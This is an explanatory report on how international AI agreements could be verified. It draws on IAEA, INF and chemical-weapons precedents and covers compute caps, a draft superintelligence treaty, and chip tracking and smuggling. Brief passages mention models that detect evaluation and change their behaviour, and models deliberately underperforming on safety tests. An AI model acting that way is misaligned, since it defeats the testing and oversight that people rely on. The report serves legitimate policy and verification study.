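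Until 1991 the IAEA checked declared sites for diversion of nuclear material and did not search for undeclared ones. In Iraq, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992) writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the buildings they saw covered little more than a quarter of the site. After the Gulf War, missions ordered by the Security Council, one of them led by Thorne, uncovered a large secret weapons programme.

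The first mission, in May 1991, quickly located most of the declared nuclear fuel, with Iraqi help. It could not prove that anything else had existed, because someone had stripped the suspect buildings and scattered debris to cover the traces. But at Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for one. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the team had left. Veterans of the Manhattan Project studied pictures of Tarmiya. The inspectors had begun by looking for centrifuges, but the discs turned out to be magnets for separating uranium by a method that the United States had abandoned decades earlier.

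The second team followed the discs to a military camp, where guards kept it out for three days. By the time the inspectors got in, the equipment was gone. They then arrived unannounced at another camp. While officials argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment out the back. Within days Iraq admitted to three methods of enriching uranium and to almost 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

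Inspectors can find a hidden programme, but those in Iraq had foreign intelligence, the right to arrive without notice, and a ceasefire resolution that the defeated country had been made to accept. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former inspector calls these "dream conditions for verification". No leading AI power would grant them voluntarily. The clue at Tarmiya, its heavy electricity use, is more encouraging, because a large data centre also needs far more electricity than most of the buildings it might be disguised as.

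The failure before 1991 led to a five-year review and, in 1997, to a new model agreement, the Additional Protocol. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) explains that the protocol made the absence of undeclared activities an explicit goal. A state that accepts it declares much more about its nuclear industry, and the agency may ask whether the declaration is complete and visit many more places. But states can decline it. At the end of 2024, 47 states had a basic safeguards agreement in force but no protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

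Tips from outsiders have continued to matter. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections then found violations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Inspectors can also lose access abruptly. The IAEA stopped all verification in Iran when Israel attacked nuclear sites there in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). By November its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to those that were hit.

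Iraq supports Koopmanschap and Barten's worry about hidden chips, because routine inspection there worked roughly as designed and still missed the programme that mattered.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up a whole class of missiles. One difficulty was that the banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25 and differed in its warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). So the two countries stationed inspectors at each other's factories. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial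 Intelligence?*.

START I, a later treaty on long-range weapons, also provided for round-the-clock inspectors, who could check any vehicle or container big enough to hold a forbidden item. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits and data exchanges instead. Wasil and colleagues suggest this change came about because permanent teams were expensive and the two countries had come to trust each other more.

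Inspection at the gate works because a missile is large and has to leave by road or rail. It is a promising model for chip factories, which also ship physical products, though much smaller ones. It would be nearly useless for a finished AI model, which can leave a data centre through a cable. Votkinsk shows that two hostile nuclear powers will tolerate each other's inspectors at a sensitive military plant for years if the arrangement is reciprocal and the inspectors have a narrow task.

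### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because its inspectors deal with materials that ordinary industry uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how it works. The convention sorts chemicals into lists by how easily someone could misuse them, and states declare their facilities and trade each year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared sites, take samples and compare the records. States have declared 97 weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

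Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site at as little as 12 hours' notice, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. A verifier of AI would want the same power, but Baker and colleagues point out that nobody has ever carried out a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, but no state invoked the procedure even when Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with OPCW inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the need for a government to make a formal accusation, which governments avoid when the suspect has a powerful ally. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits the convention with making covert programmes difficult and providing "clear consequences", which seems too generous given what happened in Syria.

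The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and relies on promises, voluntary exchanges of information and consultations. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. This case is often cited as evidence that a treaty without verification is worthless. It lends that view some support, although biological laboratories are small and inspectors might have missed them too. When diplomats tried to add a verification protocol in the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets. AI companies, whose most valuable secrets are in their code and model files, would have at least as much reason to object.

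### A sensor network without inspections

The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests relies much less on inspection visits than the negotiators of 1963 expected to. Its sensor network has 337 facilities around the world, which send data by satellite to a central office that passes them on to member states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative explains that any party may request an on-site inspection if the data look suspicious.

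However, the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The sensors can therefore detect a suspicious explosion, but no government yet has the right to demand a visit to the site. An AI regime could easily end up in the same position if governments found sensors easier to accept than inspectors. Detection would also be harder, because a training run does not send a shock wave across borders as an explosion does. The most informative sensors would have to be at the data centre itself, where the inspected state could refuse them.

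### Patterns across 33 treaties

Individual cases can mislead, so it helps to look at many treaties together. Andersson Sundén and colleagues did this in an analysis from a two-day research event, published in June 2026. They used a database at Uppsala University of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguished between inspectors who were officials of the treaty partners, staff of an organisation that the treaty created, and staff of an organisation that already existed.

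In treaties between two states, the partners inspected each other 95% of the time. Institutions supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time in treaties among many states, against 4.9% in two-state treaties, presumably because a hundred countries cannot arrange mutual visits as two can, and because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and electronic seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other.

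The database also covers "national technical means", a state's own ways of watching others, such as satellites, that don't need the other state's consent. Ten clauses forbid interfering with these methods and seven forbid concealing things from them, all in two-state treaties. In an AI treaty, such a clause might stop a government from disguising a data centre's cooling equipment from satellites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that a treaty among many states should protect these methods too, which would be new.

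These figures show what negotiators wrote into treaties, but not which arrangements caught cheats. The numbers are also small. If the percentages count mechanisms, 4.9% represents at most four of the 99, so the comparisons between two-state treaties and the rest are rough. The database also leaves out failed negotiations, though it is a good guide to what states have been willing to sign. On that evidence, an agreement between only Washington and Beijing would probably rely on mutual inspection and satellites, while a wider one would need a permanent staff and more sensors.

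### Which IAEA methods carry over

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one at a time instead of arguing in general about an "IAEA for AI". For each tool, Krawec looks for a counterpart in model development or computing hardware and asks how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would support it, and how soon it could start.

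The IAEA's database of public information is the easiest to copy. Software collects news, trade announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility, and analysts correct the labels. Independent researchers could build a version for AI without any government's permission, so Krawec rates its feasibility high. Krawec rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting medium. Some states already tell the IAEA more than they must, and AI companies already publish documents about new models, but both can stop at any time.

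The itemised inventory of nuclear material gets a low rating. Its counterpart would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec considers the idea sound but thinks it needs an organisation with the power to demand the list, and none exists. The low rating reflects politics and would rise once governments signed a treaty. Until then, the higher-rated methods are generally the less useful ones for verifying state programmes, because public information reveals least about secret military projects and Krawec's voluntary schemes address companies rather than armies.

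The agency's practice of comparing what a state reports with what inspectors measure and what outsiders publish or pass on is perhaps the most useful one to borrow. To go undetected, a false declaration has to agree with several sources that the state does not fully control.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws further parallels with nuclear controls. It compares a register of chips to nuclear accounting, control of the chip supply chain to limits on enrichment, and measurement of a data centre's power use to environmental sampling. The last parallel is weak because inspectors who wipe a surface in a nuclear plant can find particles that reveal what happened there long before. Power readings cover only the period after the meter was installed, and a chip looks the same after training a forbidden model as it did before.

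### Where the comparison breaks down

AI is useful almost everywhere, and critics often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow technology by comparison. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A chemical inspector can often just check whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The difference between AI and uranium is smaller, because uranium also has civilian uses. Barnard and colleagues faced nearly the same problem in 1946, and their remedy of controlling who possesses the material, rather than what it is used for, could also work for chips.

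That remedy depended on uranium being the only possible starting point for atomic energy. Barnard and colleagues wrote that this made their problem manageable, and that it would be vastly harder if clay or iron would do. AI currently depends in a similar way on large collections of specialised chips. If algorithms improve until ordinary computers suffice, AI will be much harder to control.

Copying is a deeper problem. Nuclear accounting works because removing a kilogram of plutonium from a site leaves its stock a kilogram short. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory will not reveal the theft. A verifier can therefore account for chips roughly as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, but not for models. Hatz reports the same concern from a study that favours controlling chips but warns that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel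 and could undermine controls on hardware.

A model has no property like radioactivity that experts from rival countries can measure and agree on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that arms control has relied on physical measurements against objective standards, and that research into the inner workings of models cannot yet supply evidence that all experts would accept. Unlike uranium, a model may also change its behaviour when it is tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect that they are under evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to the model's files does not solve this.

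These objections are strong against treaties about what a model can do, but much weaker against treaties about how many chips a state has and how it uses them. Hatz finds a similar division in the literature. Some scholars doubt that AI verification can match nuclear verification, while an earlier study by Baker argues that the difficulties could shrink to levels that nuclear inspectors have managed, if the rules focus on hardware and preparation starts early. Baker's argument is plausible for declared chips but less so for hidden ones, since nuclear inspectors often depended on luck and spies to find what states had hidden.

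The last difference is that AI changes quickly. The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have barely changed, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities are superseded every 6 to 24 months. The IAEA took six years after the discovery in Iraq to adopt the Additional Protocol, long enough for three to twelve such cycles in AI. A treaty could leave the technical details to a body that can revise them without another ratification. Barnard and colleagues proposed going further by requiring the inspectorate to do its own research, so that it knew at least as much as the people it was inspecting.

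## The rules to be checked and what states would declare

An inspector can check a rule only if it refers to something an inspector can observe. Inspectors could not check a ban on building dangerous AI, because two governments could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous. They could more easily check a ban on training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, because a calculation that large needs many chips running for a long time. Arms control treaties have often set numerical limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, and a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

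Both are precedents for *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI believes that building superintelligence under current conditions would probably kill everyone. The drafters would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier work on verification calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for ability. A compute limit also applies before a dangerous model is built, when there is no model to test yet.

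The draft treaty presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove a laboratory's intent. The 1946 plan for atomic energy similarly treated an unauthorised uranium mine as a "red light".

### Four kinds of rule

The least demanding rule is advance notice of large training runs, as in Daley's "reciprocal warning". Scher and colleagues sketch an early stage in which the United States and China would combine such notice with a yearly exchange of confidential descriptions of their most consequential systems. The descriptions would cover purpose, abilities, hardware and sites but leave out the model files and algorithms. The verifier would only have to detect unannounced large runs.

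A cap on training compute is harder to check because the verifier has to add up work done at different times. A state could train a model up to the limit, stop, and later continue under a new name. A new model starts from random numbers, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how a treaty could require states to draw them from a source the verifier can check. A disguised continuation would start from numbers that earlier training had already shaped, and the verifier could see this in the first snapshot.

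Some versions of a cap need much less information. The parties could agree to arrange chips in small groups with slow connections between them, which would make large models slower and more expensive to train. An inspector could confirm the arrangement without learning what the chips were doing. But the arrangement would slow permitted work too, and Harack and colleagues doubt that it could ever amount to a complete ban.

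Required safety tests deal with the danger directly, but the verifier has to know that the tested model is the one the state uses, that the tests measure the right things, and that the model is not deliberately underperforming. According to MIRI, as of 2026 AI abilities are still outpacing evaluators' capacity to test them. A state could honestly pass every required test and still have a dangerous model, so tests make more sense as an addition to a cap than as a replacement for one.

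A halt is the easiest rule to check if it requires chips to be switched off, because an inspector only needs to confirm that they stay off. It is one of the hardest if it stops training but lets people go on using existing models, because the inspector then has to tell training from inference on the same chips.

### Which agreements are verifiable

Harack and colleagues, at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative and elsewhere, sort possible agreements into five families and rate how well states could verify an example of each. For regulation, they rate two examples because these differ so much in how well states could verify them.

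| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
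| Regulate | Rules on data centre computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing knowledge or chips faces political limits because the state that gives them away has to tolerate the risk of misuse. Weapons get a low rating because inspecting them tends to reveal military secrets. Caps and required tests both fall under regulation of data centres, whose rating rises from "no" to "yes".

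These ratings are judgements, though Harack and colleagues reach them by assuming, pessimistically, that developers can split training across many data centres with little loss, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that treaties may have to cover even secret military uses. The "yes" for data centres depends partly on a neutral facility where the parties could run checks on sensitive data without seeing it. They acknowledge that such a facility faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution, so the rating is best read as a forecast that research will solve them.

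### How low to set a cap

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give numerical limits. They are the draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre. Their strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on processing speed |
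|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

These limits matter to an inspector mainly as numbers of chips and days. In a real training run, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, roughly 40% of its maximum, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, which could be 29,000 chips for a day or 1,000 chips for 29 days.

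| Limit | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 years | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5,000 years | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues say 16 chips would need two years, not five, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and run at half their maximum speed. Less precise arithmetic could become a loophole if its operations counted for less, so the draft treaty counts them in full.

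A loose cap is much easier to verify than a strict one. Outsiders can usually detect a site of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody hides it. A site of that size would need eight years to break a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only three days to break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The strict cap leaves a wider margin before AI becomes dangerous, but the verifier has to find sites with only a few hundred chips.

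### The draft treaty's limits and coverage

The draft treaty accepts that burden. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The files of many such models are public, so the treaty does not ban their use, but it does ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an older model further.

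A state would have to report each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it began and give supervised access to all the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. They could not take data away. The treaty's technical body, which answers to a council led by the two countries, could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Anyone could train below 10²² FLOP without approval. The technical body could also allow larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

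Whether the treaty covers a data centre depends on its hardware, not its owner, so military data centres are included. Sensitive sites could have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated checks. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same task. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

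Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would affect very few private individuals. It also fits the training limits fairly well, because 16 chips could complete a training run in the monitored range in days or weeks but would need years to complete one in the banned range. Scher and colleagues describe all their numbers as best guesses.

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, whereas Harack and colleagues think rules on data centres cannot yet be verified. They disagree mostly about secrecy. Harack and colleagues want checks that protect secrets even at military sites. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors stand beside the chips and read the code, and would switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. A cap could therefore come into force years earlier if governments accepted intrusive inspections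 or shutdowns, but armed forces are the least likely to accept either.

### What a state would declare first

Under the draft treaty, each state would submit a register of its chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Together with the treaty's other reporting duties, a first declaration would contain:

- the location of every site above the 16-H100 line
- the type and number of AI chips at each site, with serial numbers where available
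- the connections between the chips, since fast connections make large training runs easier
- broken, surplus and retired chips, which count as working until inspectors certify their destruction
- each planned training run above 10²² FLOP, with its code, data and expected compute
- planned movements of chips, at least 14 days ahead.

The register covers hardware but not finished models, so the verifier might learn of an old military model only when the state declared that it was running the model or wanted to train it further.

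Some governments would worry that a complete list of their data centres could be used to choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the declaration in a cryptographic escrow. The state would prepare the full list on the first day but hand over only a short code calculated from it. Later it would reveal entries one at a time, on a schedule or in response to a challenge. The verifier would check each entry against the code, which would prevent the state from secretly changing the list. The state could still lie when it first prepared the list, so the verifier would need the right to demand entries at random or for places it already suspected. The parties could also exempt a small number of sites at first and reduce that number over time.

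### Errors and late corrections

Large organisations lose track of equipment, so some declarations would be wrong even if nobody meant to deceive. The draft treaty has no separate procedure for honest mistakes. A state could correct its register at the next 90-day update. If another state questioned an entry first, the inspected state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A state that discovered a forbidden training run on its own territory would have to stop it and report it. But the draft does not specify whether a state that volunteers a correction has still committed a violation.

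The question would come up quickly, because the draft's deadlines do not match. The main text gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the 16-H100 line. Under an appendix, authorities would register sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would have two years for the rest. A state that followed the appendix could therefore be in breach of the treaty on day 121.

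The chip-day calculation gives a rough idea of how many undeclared chips a treaty could tolerate. A hidden cluster would need about 320 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the 90 days between updates, and about 5,800 to reach it in the five days allowed for an answer. A server room with 20 forgotten chips is therefore a clerical error, while several thousand missing chips would need an explanation within a day or two. A sensible rule might excuse small omissions if the state reported them before anyone asked and inspectors could examine the chips and their records. It might treat large or repeated omissions as possible violations. Without such a rule, an official who found the forgotten server room would have a good reason not to report it.

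### Why a fixed threshold loses force

A compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹, in five years, which is below even the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Sixteen H100s would take five years to train the model with today's algorithms, but about a week with the algorithms available in five years' time.

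Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors might have little warning of another such jump.

The threefold figure is an average of past progress, and it may well be too low now if Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development. At a threefold annual improvement, a model that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP would need less than 10²² in a little over four years. At a tenfold annual improvement, that would take two years.

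A developer can also spread training over many sites. MIRI points out that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to use small ones. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days if the connections between them caused no delay. In practice they would cause some, though it may not remain large. The draft treaty makes this arrangement illegal by treating chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover that chips at different sites were working together.

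One response is to lower the threshold regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an expert panel that would use broad tests of ability as a guide and lower the threshold when a new model matched the previous best with less compute. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without full parliamentary approval. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The body would also test models trained in the monitored range to learn what a given amount of compute could achieve. Safety tests are better suited to this than to certifying individual models, because a somewhat inaccurate result would only put the limit slightly too high or too low.

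A lower limit would mean finding smaller sites, so Scher and colleagues also want to slow the limit's fall by restricting research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work, but they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. These research restrictions are probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a new algorithm may leave no physical trace until somebody uses it.

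The plan to follow researchers also assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research substantially, so they could concentrate on preventing new training. If AI agents now do a significant share of that research, as Amodei's account suggests, a verifier would also have to check what existing models are working on. Scher and colleagues expected this to be much harder than detecting a new training run, and thought it might become impossible as models improved.

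## Tracking AI chips from factory to data centre

To check a state's declaration of its chips, a verifier needs records that the state did not write. The most useful records come from the companies that make, sell and install the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that a verifier should rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and any single data centre matters less as developers get better at splitting a training run across many sites.

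### From the factory to retirement

An AI chip starts as part of a silicon disc called a wafer. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using ASML's machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory in small stacks. A packaging plant then joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten write that no alternative has a comparable scale or success rate. Server makers build the finished chips into computers for data centres.

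| Stage | Who could record it | What an inspector would compare |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Chip factory | Wafers started, working processors and scrap |
| Memory | Memory makers | Stacks shipped and stacks that packaging plants used |
| Packaging and testing | Packaging plant | Processors and memory received, finished chips and failures |
| Sale | Chip designer, server maker, customs | Deliveries, receipts, and export and import records |
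| Installation | Data centre operator | Serial numbers in the register and in the racks |
| Moves and repairs | Operator and carrier | Chips that left one site and chips that reached the next |
| Retirement | Operator and recycler | Register entries and chips that inspectors saw destroyed |

These records are useful mainly because they overlap. Each H100 needs five stacks of memory, so five million stacks should yield about a million H100s, minus the known share that fail. A factory that diverted good processors by recording them as scrap would still need memory for them. At least two companies, probably in different countries, would have to falsify their records to hide the diversion.

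AI chips are hardest to track after the manufacturer sells them. Chip makers record revenue when they deliver to an immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project by the research group Epoch AI. Weeks or months can then pass before the chips are running in a data centre. A treaty would therefore need reports from assemblers and resellers as well as manufacturers.

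Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would still work if a treaty lowered its compute threshold, because inspectors would follow each chip individually. Stealing chips in transit would become more tempting, since a cheat would need fewer. They judge that nobody today could build a secret factory capable of making frontier AI chips, and that even a smaller one would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

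### China's own production

Until recently, nearly every important link in this chain was in the United States or in places friendly to it. China has now partly built its own chain. Over the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate Huawei's position. It also reflects a pause in official Nvidia exports after the US government tightened its controls. The US still allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

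China's chip manufacturers remain at a disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that export controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of producing chips at scale, and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

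The supply chain is still concentrated, but an agreement could no longer rely on TSMC's records alone. Inspectors would need the same access to Chinese chip factories as to Taiwanese ones, and Beijing would have to grant it. Delay makes tracking harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that manufacturing is becoming less concentrated, and that the time left to act may be about as long as it takes to develop new security features and get them into widespread use.

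### Registers, seals and counts

A chip register would list each chip's type, identity, owner and location. Manufacturers already give their chips serial numbers, but no international register exists. Anyone can copy a serial number onto another device, so a secret digital key stored inside the chip would be a better identifier. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the register. To impersonate the chip, a cheat would have to extract the key, and Scher and Thiergart caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to stop a well-resourced state from doing so.

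The low-tech alternative is for inspectors to visit each declared site, count the chips, install cameras and seal the racks. A tamper-evident seal shows that somebody has opened the rack, though it does not keep anyone out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI hardware generally, as it is for nuclear inspectors, and that nobody should wait for tamper-proof equipment. Scher and Thiergart say site inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in.

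Inspectors could check a random sample of the declared chips instead of counting them all. If a state declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, inspectors who check 300 randomly chosen entries have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Smaller diversions require larger samples. To have the same chance of detecting that 320 H100s are missing, enough to reach the draft treaty's cap within 90 days, inspectors would need to check about 930 entries, which is still less than 1% of the register.

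The calculation assumes that inspectors choose which chips to check and that the operator cannot borrow replacements from another site before the inspectors arrive. Seals and short-notice inspections make such borrowing harder. But even a perfect count only confirms the register, because chips that a state left off it would never be sampled.

### Chips already sold

Inspectors can track a new chip from the day it is made, but for one sold three years ago, they have to reconstruct its history from sales records and then find it. Epoch AI's accounts, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, indicate how many chips outsiders can trace. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owning company. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown.

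These units are almost certainly H100-equivalents, though Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error of about a million H100-equivalents and described it as around 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Epoch AI estimates who owns the 15.7 million chips rather than tracing each one by serial number. It starts from the chip makers' sales and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its headline figures are the medians of a statistical model. The method works best for the biggest buyers. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

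Ownership also doesn't show who is using a chip or where. If OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Epoch AI counts them as Microsoft's. "China" means companies based there, wherever they keep their chips, not the Chinese government. Estimates for the country vary with what analysts include. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds.

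Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. These are probably scattered among many owners, most of them innocent, but a state would need only a tiny fraction of the missing chips to break a strict cap.

Tracking new AI chips from the factory would cover a growing share of the world's AI computing power, but not all of it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If growth continued at that rate, tracked chips would make up about 60% of the world's capacity after one year of tracking and 84% after two.

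Tracking new chips stops the number of untracked chips from growing, but somebody still has to search for the older ones. Until those wore out, a government could use them to exceed a fixed cap as easily as before. A treaty that limited chip production would also keep them a larger share of the total than they would otherwise be.

### Smuggling

When nobody tracks AI chips after the sale, smugglers can get large numbers of them past American export controls, though how many they have smuggled is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think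 tank, earlier estimated a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Customs data can also point to possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a pattern it describes as consistent with smuggling. Trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap justifies an investigation but does not prove smuggling. An inspectorate with access to both countries' shipping records could look for the shipments that account for the gap.

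The manufacturer may not know where its chips went either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known, as Gioino reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). Huang also told senators that Nvidia had found no evidence that chips sent to Malaysia were diverted, although it had blacklisted one customer, Megaspeed, over suspicious activity, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was involved in smuggling, which it denies.

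Tracking could still work despite this smuggling. China never agreed to the American controls and has little reason to enforce them, and the controls did not include a system for following each chip to its final site. A treaty could secure China's cooperation and include such a system. The smuggling estimates are more worrying for the starting inventory, because hundreds of thousands of chips may already be with owners experienced at hiding them.

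### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

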